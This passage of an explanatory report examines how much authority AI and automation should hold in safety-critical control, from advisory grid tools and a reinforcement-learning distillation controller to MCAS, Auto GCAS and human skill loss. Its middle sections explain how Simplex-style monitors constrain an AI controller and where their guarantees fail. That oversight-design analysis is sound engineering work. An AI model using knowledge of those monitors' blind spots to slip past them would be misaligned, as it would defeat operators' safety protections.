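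The computer does this work in advance and stores the results in a large table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation, allowing for measurement errors, and looks up the matching results. The US standards body RTCA published a standard for the airliner version in 2018. In its developers' simulations, ACAS X had a lower risk of collision and produced fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS.

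A pilot with five seconds to respond can't inspect the table of scores behind a collision-avoidance system's advice, or judge whether its designers gave false alarms the right weight. Engineers have to check the system before installation, when they can run it through millions of simulated encounters and look for bad advice. This works for collision avoidance because the task is narrow and its physics are well understood. A system that advised operators across a whole chemical plant would face a much wider range of situations, and engineers would find it harder to test enough of them to justify telling operators to obey it.

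### A slower adviser for the Dutch power grid

TenneT, which operates the Dutch high-voltage grid, has taken the opposite approach with an advisory tool called GridOptions. The tool deals with congestion, which occurs when a power line would have to carry more than its safe limit. Operators can pay power stations to change their output, but they can sometimes avoid that expense by changing how lines connect inside substations, which reroutes the electricity. Choosing which connections to change is difficult because there are so many possible combinations.

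*GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a first version of the tool that covers nine substations. On the evening before each working day, the tool uses forecasts of supply and demand to quickly estimate the load on the lines for every layout within its limits, including the load if a component failed. It keeps the layouts that stay safe for long periods and arranges them in sequence to form plans for the day. Some plans reduce the load as far as possible, while others need less switching. The tool then picks 20 to 30 varied plans and checks them with the simulator that operators already use. The process takes about an hour.

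The operators have an evening to compare the plans, choose one and carry out the switching themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) argues that showing evidence for and against several options makes better use of operators' expertise than a single proposal they can only accept or reject. It should also reduce both blind trust and blanket rejection. But all the plans rest on the same forecasts, so if the solar power forecast is badly wrong, all of them may be wrong.

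In TenneT's own evaluation of GridOptions, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) observed all eight senior operators who used the tool. All of them completed the 11 set tasks, though some needed help, and their trust in AI tools averaged a moderate 69 out of 100. The three who also rated usability and workload found the tool easy to use and undemanding. The researchers never gave the operators a poor recommendation or put them under stress, so the evaluation shows that operators can use the tool, but not whether they would catch its mistakes.

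The designers also want operators and AI to refine plans together. In *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*, Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster criticise such tools for offering only "one-way assistance". Speed is another limitation. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple plans from GridOptions could reduce congestion by 10 to 20 per cent, but that it calculates too slowly to plan for anything sooner than the next day. A review by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that the most detailed calculations in existing tools of this kind were too slow for same-day decisions, and that the tools' interfaces were poorly suited to control rooms.

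A faster version of GridOptions would help when a line fails unexpectedly. But an operator with two minutes to prevent an overload couldn't compare 30 plans, and would probably take whichever one the tool listed first. Before TenneT used the tool this way, the tool would need a test that its evaluation left out, in which operators choose under time pressure from a mix of good and bad plans.

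## AI that acts inside the control loop

Engineers can let an AI act at several points in a plant, and their choice determines what can still stop a wrong output.

### Setpoints, valves and emergency protection

At the tank plant, a conventional controller holds the level at eight metres by changing the pump's speed, and a float switch cuts the power at 9.5 metres. An AI could do any of three jobs there.

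- Adjusting setpoints. The AI changes the target level, for example to seven metres before a quiet weekend, and the conventional controller works out the pump speeds.
- Moving equipment directly. The AI replaces the conventional controller and sends speeds to the pump itself. Elsewhere it might move a valve or the control surfaces of an aircraft.
- Providing emergency protection. The AI replaces the float switch and decides when to cut the power.

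Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, sorts its own AI products in a similar way. One kind sets valve positions, another enters target values for existing controllers, and a third only suggests target values to operators.

Adjusting setpoints is often the safest of the three jobs, because the conventional controller still responds to disturbances between the AI's decisions. But that controller doesn't check whether the setpoint is sensible. If the AI sets the tank level to 9.4 metres, the controller will hold it there, just below the float switch. An AI that can choose any setpoint may therefore have more authority than one that controls the pump directly but only between 40 and 80 per cent of full speed.

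Bye (2026) writes in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that a learned controller for a tank's level in a nuclear plant could be acceptable if engineers limit its inputs and outputs, test it for that one use and keep separate safety systems in case it fails. An AI that provides emergency protection may have no such backup, and Bye doesn't think emergency shutdown systems are ready for AI. The nuclear industry has been sceptical even of ordinary digital equipment in those systems. Bye notes that an AI developer might be satisfied with correct answers 94 per cent of the time, while nuclear control engineers work with failure rates of around one in a million.

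### How a learned controller differs from a conventional one

Most conventional controllers use a method called PID, for "proportional-integral-derivative", which Yokogawa dates to 1922. The controller calculates the error, which is the target minus the measured value, and adds up three responses to it:

*output = base + P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of the error*

Suppose the tank has been half a metre too low for ten minutes and has just begun to rise by five centimetres a minute. With a base speed of 50 per cent and invented values of 20, 2 and 40 for P, I and D, the pump speed is 50 + 20 × 0.5 + 2 × 5 + 40 × (−0.05), or 68 per cent. The last term is negative because the level is already rising.

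Engineers can do this calculation for any reading, including readings the plant has never produced. But Yokogawa says PID can't deal with several disturbances at once or with frequent changes of target. A more elaborate method, advanced process control (APC), uses a mathematical model of the plant to feed setpoints to PID controllers, but it works poorly during rapid vaporisation or major changes in raw materials. Experienced operators then have to take over.

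A learned controller gets its behaviour from data or practice. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Designers might reward it for saving steam and penalise it for letting a tank get too full. Since trial and error on a live plant would be dangerous, the program usually practises in a simulator or learns from old records. It often stores what it learns in a neural network, as thousands or millions of numbers that an engineer can't read as rules.

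A controller that behaves well in training won't necessarily behave well elsewhere. If the simulator never included a stuck level sensor, the engineers have little basis for predicting how the controller will respond to one. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls machine-learning components "inherently unverifiable" and cites research in which changing a single pixel drastically altered a model's output. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, so "inherently" is too strong, but the paper notes that these methods don't scale to the large networks in modern autonomous systems.

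Even a model that predicts accurately can be useless for control. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how different actions would affect the energy use of a building's cooling plant. Their historical data came from a rule-based controller that often took the same actions, so the data contained little about what other actions would do. The model often predicted energy use from the plant's condition alone, regardless of the proposed action. These predictions fitted the data well but gave a controller no basis for choosing between actions.

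Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal this problem. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one input at a time. For example, they raised a chiller's temperature setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit and compared the model's predicted change in energy use with the change engineers expected. Such tests can expose a known kind of mistake, but somebody has to think of each one.

### The distillation tower at ENEOS Materials

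A learned controller has been moving valves at a Japanese chemical plant since 2022. Most of the evidence comes from the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, and Yokogawa, which co-developed the AI and sells it. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026).

The plant purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, in a distillation tower, which separates liquids with different boiling points. Operators had to keep the product pure and the liquid in the tower at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible to save steam. Rain or snow could upset this balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. PID and APC hadn't solved the problem, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

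The companies increased the AI's authority in steps. They first trained it in a simulator of the plant, then checked its behaviour against past and live data and examined how it would have handled earlier problems. If engineers couldn't explain its behaviour or see a clear energy benefit, they retrained it. For the next six months the AI only recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

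On 17 January 2022 the AI began moving the valves itself. According to the companies, it ran for 35 days without an operator taking over or any product failing its specification. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year, during which the outside temperature varied by about 40°C. The companies report that the AI used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control, but this figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's energy use (Yokogawa, 2023).

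ENEOS Materials formally adopted the AI in March 2023. The company reports that by 2026 the AI had been in use for more than four years, with no problems attributed to the model. Several protections remained separate from the AI throughout.

- Rule-based limits restricted what it could do.
- The control system's existing alarms still warned operators of trouble.
- Interlocks and other safety systems remained active.
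- Operators could switch the AI off and return to conventional control.

Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The off switch is the weakest of these protections in the long run, because operators may lose the skill of adjusting valves they no longer touch.

The six months of recommendations were a sensible precaution, but because operators could reject bad settings before they reached the valves, they couldn't test what would happen if the AI made several uncorrected mistakes in a row. The 35-day run tested that possibility, though only under the conditions of one winter month.

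A clean record is also weak evidence about very rare failures. If a controller failed at random once every 280 hours on average, it would still have a 5 per cent chance of running for 840 hours without a failure (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Four years is about 35,000 hours, ignoring shutdowns, so by the same calculation a clean four-year record is compatible with one failure about every 16 months. That rate may be acceptable for a controller with working interlocks behind it, but it would be far too high for a system that was the only protection against an explosion.

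*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the corresponding standard for the worst failures in commercial aviation as no more than one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through operation alone, with the same 95 per cent confidence, would take about 340,000 years without a failure. The case for the tower's safety therefore depends on the protections outside the AI, as the companies intended.

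### Google's data-centre cooling and what followed

Google moved from AI advice to direct AI control four years before ENEOS Materials did. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool data centres with less energy. Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked for similar savings without the manual work. This workload, rather than evidence that the operators' checks were unnecessary, led to the push for more AI authority. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced the original.

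Every five minutes, the newer system collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks in the cloud predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the AI chose the best combination that met its safety limits. The data centre's local control system then checked those actions against its own limits before carrying them out.

This two-layer check was one of eight safeguards. The AI also discarded low-confidence actions, and the system continuously monitored for violations and kept the cloud and the data centre in constant contact. If the AI broke a limit, the system switched automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. The system could also fall back on conventional rules, and operators could override the AI at any time.

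The reported energy savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Google had confined the AI to a narrow operating range and planned to widen it as the technology matured, which would give the AI more authority.

The company produced these figures itself by comparing the AI with historical performance. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised Google's earlier claim of a 40 per cent saving from the advisory system for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

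Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane ran a stronger test. They alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rule-based controller for three months at each of two sites. They left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand for cooling. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at a university and 13 per cent less at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Trane had improved its controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

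The AI mostly changed setpoints, though it could also turn equipment on and off. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, the learner "tunes the targets of a trusted controller". The equipment still had its own controls, and the building's management system could modify an unsafe command.

Luo and colleagues gave their AI 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the results. Software can easily enforce a limit on an action, such as a permitted range for a setpoint, by rejecting anything outside it. A limit on a result, such as a maximum water temperature, is harder to guarantee because the temperature also depends on the weather and the building. Every five minutes the AI considered about 100,000 permitted actions and discarded those that its model predicted would break a limit on the results. If the model was wrong, the chosen action could still break one. That is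 tolerable when the result is a slightly warm office, but a pressure vessel needs a relief valve that doesn't depend on the AI's predictions.

Writing the limits was also difficult. The buildings' managers could easily say whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too.

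Similar systems have since moved into faster cooling equipment. Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 account, now runs Phaidra, which sells AI cooling control, according to the company's *Breakthrough AI driven liquid cooling management*. In March 2026 Phaidra announced a liquid-cooling system for AI data centres, developed with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* says the system responds in seconds instead of minutes and reduces temperature spikes of 5 to 6°C to about 1°C. These are a vendor's claims, but the reason for the speed is plausible, since AI chips can heat up quickly when their workload jumps. Google's system ran in five-minute cycles, so an operator had a chance to review its actions between cycles. Nobody can review an action every few seconds, so the limits and the fallback have to work without human intervention.

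### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two aircraft systems that can override a pilot's actions show how much the design of a machine's authority matters, though neither uses machine learning.

MCAS was software that could push the nose of a Boeing 737 MAX down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS shortly after takeoff, and both aircraft crashed. The first aircraft's replacement sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed the error.

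The US aviation regulator's review, FAA (2020), identified several faults in the design.

- A single sensor could trigger MCAS. The aircraft had two, but the software didn't compare them.
- MCAS could repeat its command. When pilots corrected the nose with the electric trim switch and then released it, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later.
- Nothing capped the total. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it already was, until the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the movable surface they control with the column.
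- A message telling pilots that the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

A single MCAS command was survivable, but repeated commands added up. An international panel reviewed the aircraft's certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval*, the panel found that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development and reduced its trigger to one sensor. It also found that Boeing's documents for the regulator were fragmented and lacked full details of when MCAS activated and how far it could push the nose down.

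On the MAX, MCAS also overrode one of the pilots' simplest defences, a cutoff that stopped a runaway stabiliser when they moved the control column against it. This cutoff worked on every earlier Boeing airliner, according to the panel's report as quoted in Satcom Guru's *Flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019).

The last safeguard was therefore the crew, who had to recognise the problem and quickly follow the right procedure. After the first crash, the FAA required a revised procedure as an interim measure but left MCAS's authority unchanged. The second crash came four months later. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, was concerned that the pilots in both accidents hadn't responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. The pilots were dealing with several other warnings caused by the same sensor while MCAS kept moving the stabiliser.

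Boeing's redesign reduced the authority of MCAS. The software now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event and stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. This requirement would be a good rule for any AI that acts faster than its supervisors can diagnose a fault.

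### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fighter dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. During the dive, his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

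Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started that manoeuvre now, and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes control only when the path would no longer clear the ground by a safety margin, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can interrupt the manoeuvre or switch the system off. It also stays inactive during landing and refuelling, or when equipment it relies on has failed. To decide how late it should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so the system wouldn't be a nuisance if it acted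 later than that.

To be safe, Auto GCAS also had to avoid intervening unnecessarily. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In testing, it performed 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory helped develop the system, so it is not an independent source, but it is hard to see how an unconscious pilot could have recovered without it.

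| | MCAS before the redesign | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High reading from one sensor | Predicted recovery path too close to the ground |
| If its inputs fail | Could act on a false reading | Designed not to act |
| Action | Pushes the nose down | Levels the wings and pulls up |
| Duration | Could repeat every time pilots reset it | Ends when the aircraft will clear the ground |
| Pilot's control | Trim switch interrupts it only temporarily | Pilot can interrupt it or switch it off |

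The most important difference between Auto GCAS and MCAS is the effect of their errors. If Auto GCAS fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without it. If it acts unnecessarily, the aircraft usually climbs away from the ground. When MCAS acted on a false reading, it repeatedly pushed a low-flying aircraft towards the ground. Auto GCAS has great authority over the aircraft for a few seconds, but its designers restricted when it could use that authority and chose an action that normally leads to safety.

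### A simple controller that can take over

Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance, in which a simple system supervises a controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a human pilot or an AI. A monitor checks the controller's commands and the state of the equipment, and a switch gives control to a backup if the next command would be unsafe. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered a well-known version called the Simplex architecture.

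The monitor has to intervene before the system breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no action can stop it from doing so. The car is safe only if its brakes can stop it in the remaining distance:

*speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) < distance to the wall*

Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, and the brakes can slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. The AI proposes to hold its speed for another half second, which would leave the car 20 metres from the wall, too close to stop in time. The monitor rejects the command and brakes at once, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

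If the car starts in a state from which it can stop, and the monitor accepts only commands that lead to another such state, the car will never hit the wall, whatever the AI proposes. Engineers can prove this without understanding the AI, and they don't have to repeat the proof after retraining it, which makes this approach attractive for learned controllers. Hobbs and colleagues caution that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

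A sudden switch can be disruptive, so some designs intervene gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software, tested on a modified F-16, that blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre. The backup's share is zero during ordinary flight and rises towards 100 per cent as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, human pilots tried to exceed limits on altitude, acceleration and location, and the software kept the aircraft within them every time. The flights didn't test an AI pilot, but the method doesn't depend on who or what gives the commands.

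Bansal and colleagues address the risk that a cautious backup will intervene too much. In an earlier design for self-driving cars, the safety layer's only response to an obstacle the AI had missed was to bring the car to a full stop. In their new design, the AI first receives feedback on which limit it broke and can propose another action. If the second proposal also fails the check, the safety layer takes over.

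The backup can even be a learned controller. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs. The backup proposes a complete route to safety, and the monitor checks it before the main controller's next command goes ahead. If the backup later fails to find a new route, the system can follow the last one that passed. In a case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the checks guaranteed that the aircraft did not collide.

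### When no safe fallback exists

All of these designs assume that the backup can move the system to a safe state. Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume in their proof that the system starts in a safe state and that, from every safe state, the safety layer has at least one action that leads to another. A car can usually stop, and an aircraft with enough fuel can circle. Reactors and power grids can't simply be switched off, so their fallbacks are harder to carry out.

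Some processes also have a point of no return. If a chemical reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, even full cooling won't stop the temperature from rising. The backup has to take over before that point, and engineers use a mathematical model of the equipment to work out where it is. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from the model. A car that slows by 8 metres per second every second on a dry road might slow by only 4 on a wet one. It would need 50 metres to stop instead of 25, and the monitor in the earlier example would brake far too late.

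The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. Auto GCAS does nothing when equipment fails, which is reasonable when a competent pilot is flying. This would be dangerous if an AI were flying and the monitor were the main protection against its mistakes. Separate sensors for the monitor would help, for the same reason that the tank's float switch shouldn't rely on the level sensor.

Two limits can also conflict. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and to enter forbidden airspace, and the manoeuvre that avoids one may cause the other. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would. That works when one outcome is clearly less bad, which may not be the case if a chemical plant has to choose between venting toxic gas and letting a vessel rupture.

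If engineers can't find a safe fallback, they can restrict the AI so that the equipment never gets into a state that needs one. They might keep a reactor well below the temperature at which cooling fails, or let the AI change the reactor's temperature by only a degree an hour. This gives up some of the efficiency that justified using the AI. If those limits can't keep the process away from states it can't recover from, a backup controller can't make the AI's control safe, and the AI shouldn't have authority to act.

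## What happens to human supervisors as the machine does more

When an AI controls equipment, the last backup is often a person. If the AI at the tank plant fails and the conventional controller can't handle the situation, the operator has to set the pump's speed by hand. Researchers call it a return to manual control when a person resumes a task that a machine had been doing.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why human supervisors can become a weaker backup as automation improves. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they "cannot think how to automate". People used to prepare for those rare, difficult cases by running the plant every day, but the machine now does that work.

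### What supervisors lose

In studies of process control, experienced operators moved a plant to a new target with a few well-timed adjustments, while inexperienced operators overshot and made the output swing back and forth. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring a plant may control it like a beginner. If a tank's level starts to swing, that operator may not know whether a pump is faulty or the last correction was too strong. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary operation.

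Supervisors also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain mainly by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. Written procedures can't fully replace knowledge of the plant because they don't cover every fault.

A supervisor may also lack situation awareness, which Mica Endsley divides into noticing what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must take over suddenly doesn't have that time. In the earlier tank example, the operator had 25 minutes before an overflow and needed 14 to respond, including five to find the cause. If finding the cause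 takes 15 minutes instead, the response takes 24, leaving one.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the tank develops a slowly growing leak. The AI speeds up the pump and holds the level at eight metres, so the level display looks normal for hours. Once the pump reaches full speed, the level starts to fall, and the operator has to deal with a large leak with no spare pumping capacity. An alarm on unusual pump speeds would have given an earlier warning. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for such changes and "fail obviously".

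Telling supervisors to watch more carefully is unlikely to help. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alarms can alert them to problems, but somebody must notice when the alarms fail, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003. Making operators write readings in a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

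These problems get worse as automation becomes more reliable. Suppose the tank's AI fails once a year and five crews share the shifts. Each crew will face a failure about once every five years. If engineers improve the AI to fail only once in ten years, each crew will face a failure about once every 50 years, and many operators will retire without having dealt with one. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

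### Eighteen experiments on the "lumberjack effect"

Bainbridge's paper was mainly an argument, and later researchers tested parts of it. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. This is the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes performance worse when it fails. Their main evidence is their 2014 meta-analysis, which combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

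The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as the time taken to find a fault or the accuracy of a decision, and few reported the size of their effects. The meta-analysis therefore used ranks. The researchers ranked each experiment's systems from least to most automated, then ranked the results, treating any two that didn't differ significantly as a tie. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1, when the two rankings are opposite, to 1, when they match:

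*τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ √(pairs untied in the first ranking × pairs untied in the second)*

Suppose an experiment compares three systems, and people perform best with the most automated one and equally well with the other two. Of the three pairs of systems, two are in the same order on automation and performance, and one is tied on performance. Tau is therefore 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or 0.82.

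The researchers then averaged tau across the experiments that had measured each outcome.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

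The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero if automation had no effect. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and treated a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. The critical values printed beside their results are for a looser threshold of 0.10.

The benefit to routine performance is clear. The harm to manual takeovers is statistically significant, but a two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give a p-value of about 0.06. The loss of situation awareness is borderline, since recalculating its p-value from the 11 published correlations gives 0.0503 instead of 0.049. The same recalculation for workload gives about 0.11, so the evidence for a lighter workload is weaker than reported.

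The averages also don't show how large the effects were. A tau of −0.337 means more automation tended to go with worse takeovers, not that performance fell by a third. The awareness measure is especially broad because it combines people's answers about the situation with indirect signs, such as whether they followed wrong advice.

### From analysing information to choosing an action

The costs appeared mainly when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, or from informing to recommending. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that step, automation's average correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, while its correlation with performance after a return to manual control fell to −0.90.

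A plausible explanation is that people remember information better when they produce it themselves. An operator who works out a pump speed has to look at the tank's level and the customers' orders, but one who accepts a recommended 55 per cent may look at neither, and so know less about them if the AI stops working.

However, the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual control. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1, and both experiments came from members of the meta-analysis team. The result is a good reason to test this boundary further, but it can't show how much worse takeovers become in a working control room.

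*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes another of the 18 experiments, which used a simplified simulation of a NASA robotic arm. Participants steered the arm past hazards by hand, steered it along an orange line that showed the right path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct for six trials. In the seventh, it led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

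The autopilot produced the best performance when the guidance was correct and the worst when it was wrong. The orange line also improved on manual control when the guidance was correct, but did little extra harm when it was wrong. This supports preferring systems that only inform where failures are dangerous. But the experiment compared informing with acting, so it can't show how much of the autopilot's extra harm would already appear in a system that only recommends actions.

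### The dispute over trained operators

Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, measured a return to manual control, and its correlation was zero. Students who have learned a task in a few hours may respond to a failure very differently from people who have done the job for years.

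In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning then analysed a 2002 experiment with licensed nuclear operators at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Eight crews worked in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant. They used on-screen procedures to test its pressure relief system, with four degrees of automation from manual to highly automated. In each scenario, a valve stuck open and the automated procedure couldn't continue.

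The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation had no significant effect on their workload or on how well they dealt with the failure.

Wickens and colleagues reply that in this experiment the plant failed but the automation worked as designed. They would have preferred a test in which the procedure software became unavailable or suggested a wrong step. Software that still works might even make a stuck valve easier to handle. Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference, and nobody measured routine performance, so the experiment couldn't show whether better routine performance came with worse takeovers.

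They also question the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings had been. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators also reported more difficulty staying involved as automation increased, which supports the lumberjack effect.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion after adding data from two more scenarios and still finding no significant effect on response time or task performance. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that overly narrow definitions of automation failure leave out important accidents. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the MCAS software followed its rules but received false readings from a sensor.

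The stuck valve tested one kind of takeover, because the automated procedure stopped and the crew had to work out what to do. It didn't test automation that misleads people, such as an AI that confidently recommends closing the wrong valve. A crew would then have to deal with both the original fault and the bad advice.

Other simulator studies have also failed to find the predicted harm. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) describes a French experiment in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting how people dealt with failures. But most of the participants were engineers, who worked alone and didn't have to use the automated system. In a 2009 Halden study, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when equipment failed. The researchers expected crews to lose track of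 the plant, but after examining 17 probable cases, they concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

Balfe and colleagues similarly found in *Impact of Automation* that workload fell as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted operation. At the highest level of automation, performance varied least between participants. Automation that can help with a disruption may well reduce the strain on people, but these results don't show how they would manage if the automation failed during the disruption.

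Wickens and colleagues have good evidence that more automation improves routine performance in simplified tasks, and weaker evidence that it makes operators worse at taking over. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that designers can't assume this pattern holds in a nuclear control room. But their results don't establish that training keeps operators from getting worse at taking over, because an experiment that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one.

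The dispute also leaves Bainbridge's concern about skill loss largely untested. Participants in a laboratory typically use automation for hours or days, not years. The Halden crews hadn't spent their careers relying on the automated procedures, so they brought skills that a later generation might lack. A better test would compare how well crews with several years of automated work and crews with several years of manual work run the same simulated plant by hand.

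### Newer control rooms

Recent nuclear studies have compared software that asks for consent with software that acts unless someone objects. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, a 2025 study, students carried out an emergency procedure both ways. Under "management by consent", the software performed steps when the student told it to. Under "management by exception", it proceeded largely by itself, and the student could intervene.

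The students rated their overall workload about the same in both cases, at 22 and 25 on a 100-point scale. But their rating for time pressure rose from 19 with consent to 28 with exception. They responded to a second task faster with exception, in about 10 seconds compared with 12.5 with consent. Management by exception may have freed some of their attention but made them feel that they had to keep up with the software. The study measured workload, trust and performance on the second task, not how well students took over after a failure.

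Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator task. "Consensual operation" and "high automation" gave the best combined results. This is useful evidence that automation can help operators, but a plant shouldn't choose its design from a combined score alone. If failures are rare, a system can score well on average and still leave operators unable to handle a serious failure.

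In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools in power grid*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators regarded automation as essential because electricity supply has become more volatile, but they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. These worries came partly from past experience with too many tools and outdated systems. Such a small survey can't establish how common these views are, or whether the operators' skills have declined.

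### Displays, practice and adaptive allocation

One remedy is transparency, which means showing people what the automation is doing, why, and what information it is using. Wickens describes a test with 48 people with air traffic control experience. Software recommended manoeuvres to keep simulated aircraft apart, and its advice was reliable for several rounds. It then recommended a manoeuvre that would have avoided one aircraft but led into the path of another.

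Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft from the side, which made differences in altitude easier to see than on an ordinary radar screen. The display improved routine performance slightly and greatly reduced the harm from the first bad recommendation. Participants who had it also answered questions about the traffic more accurately.

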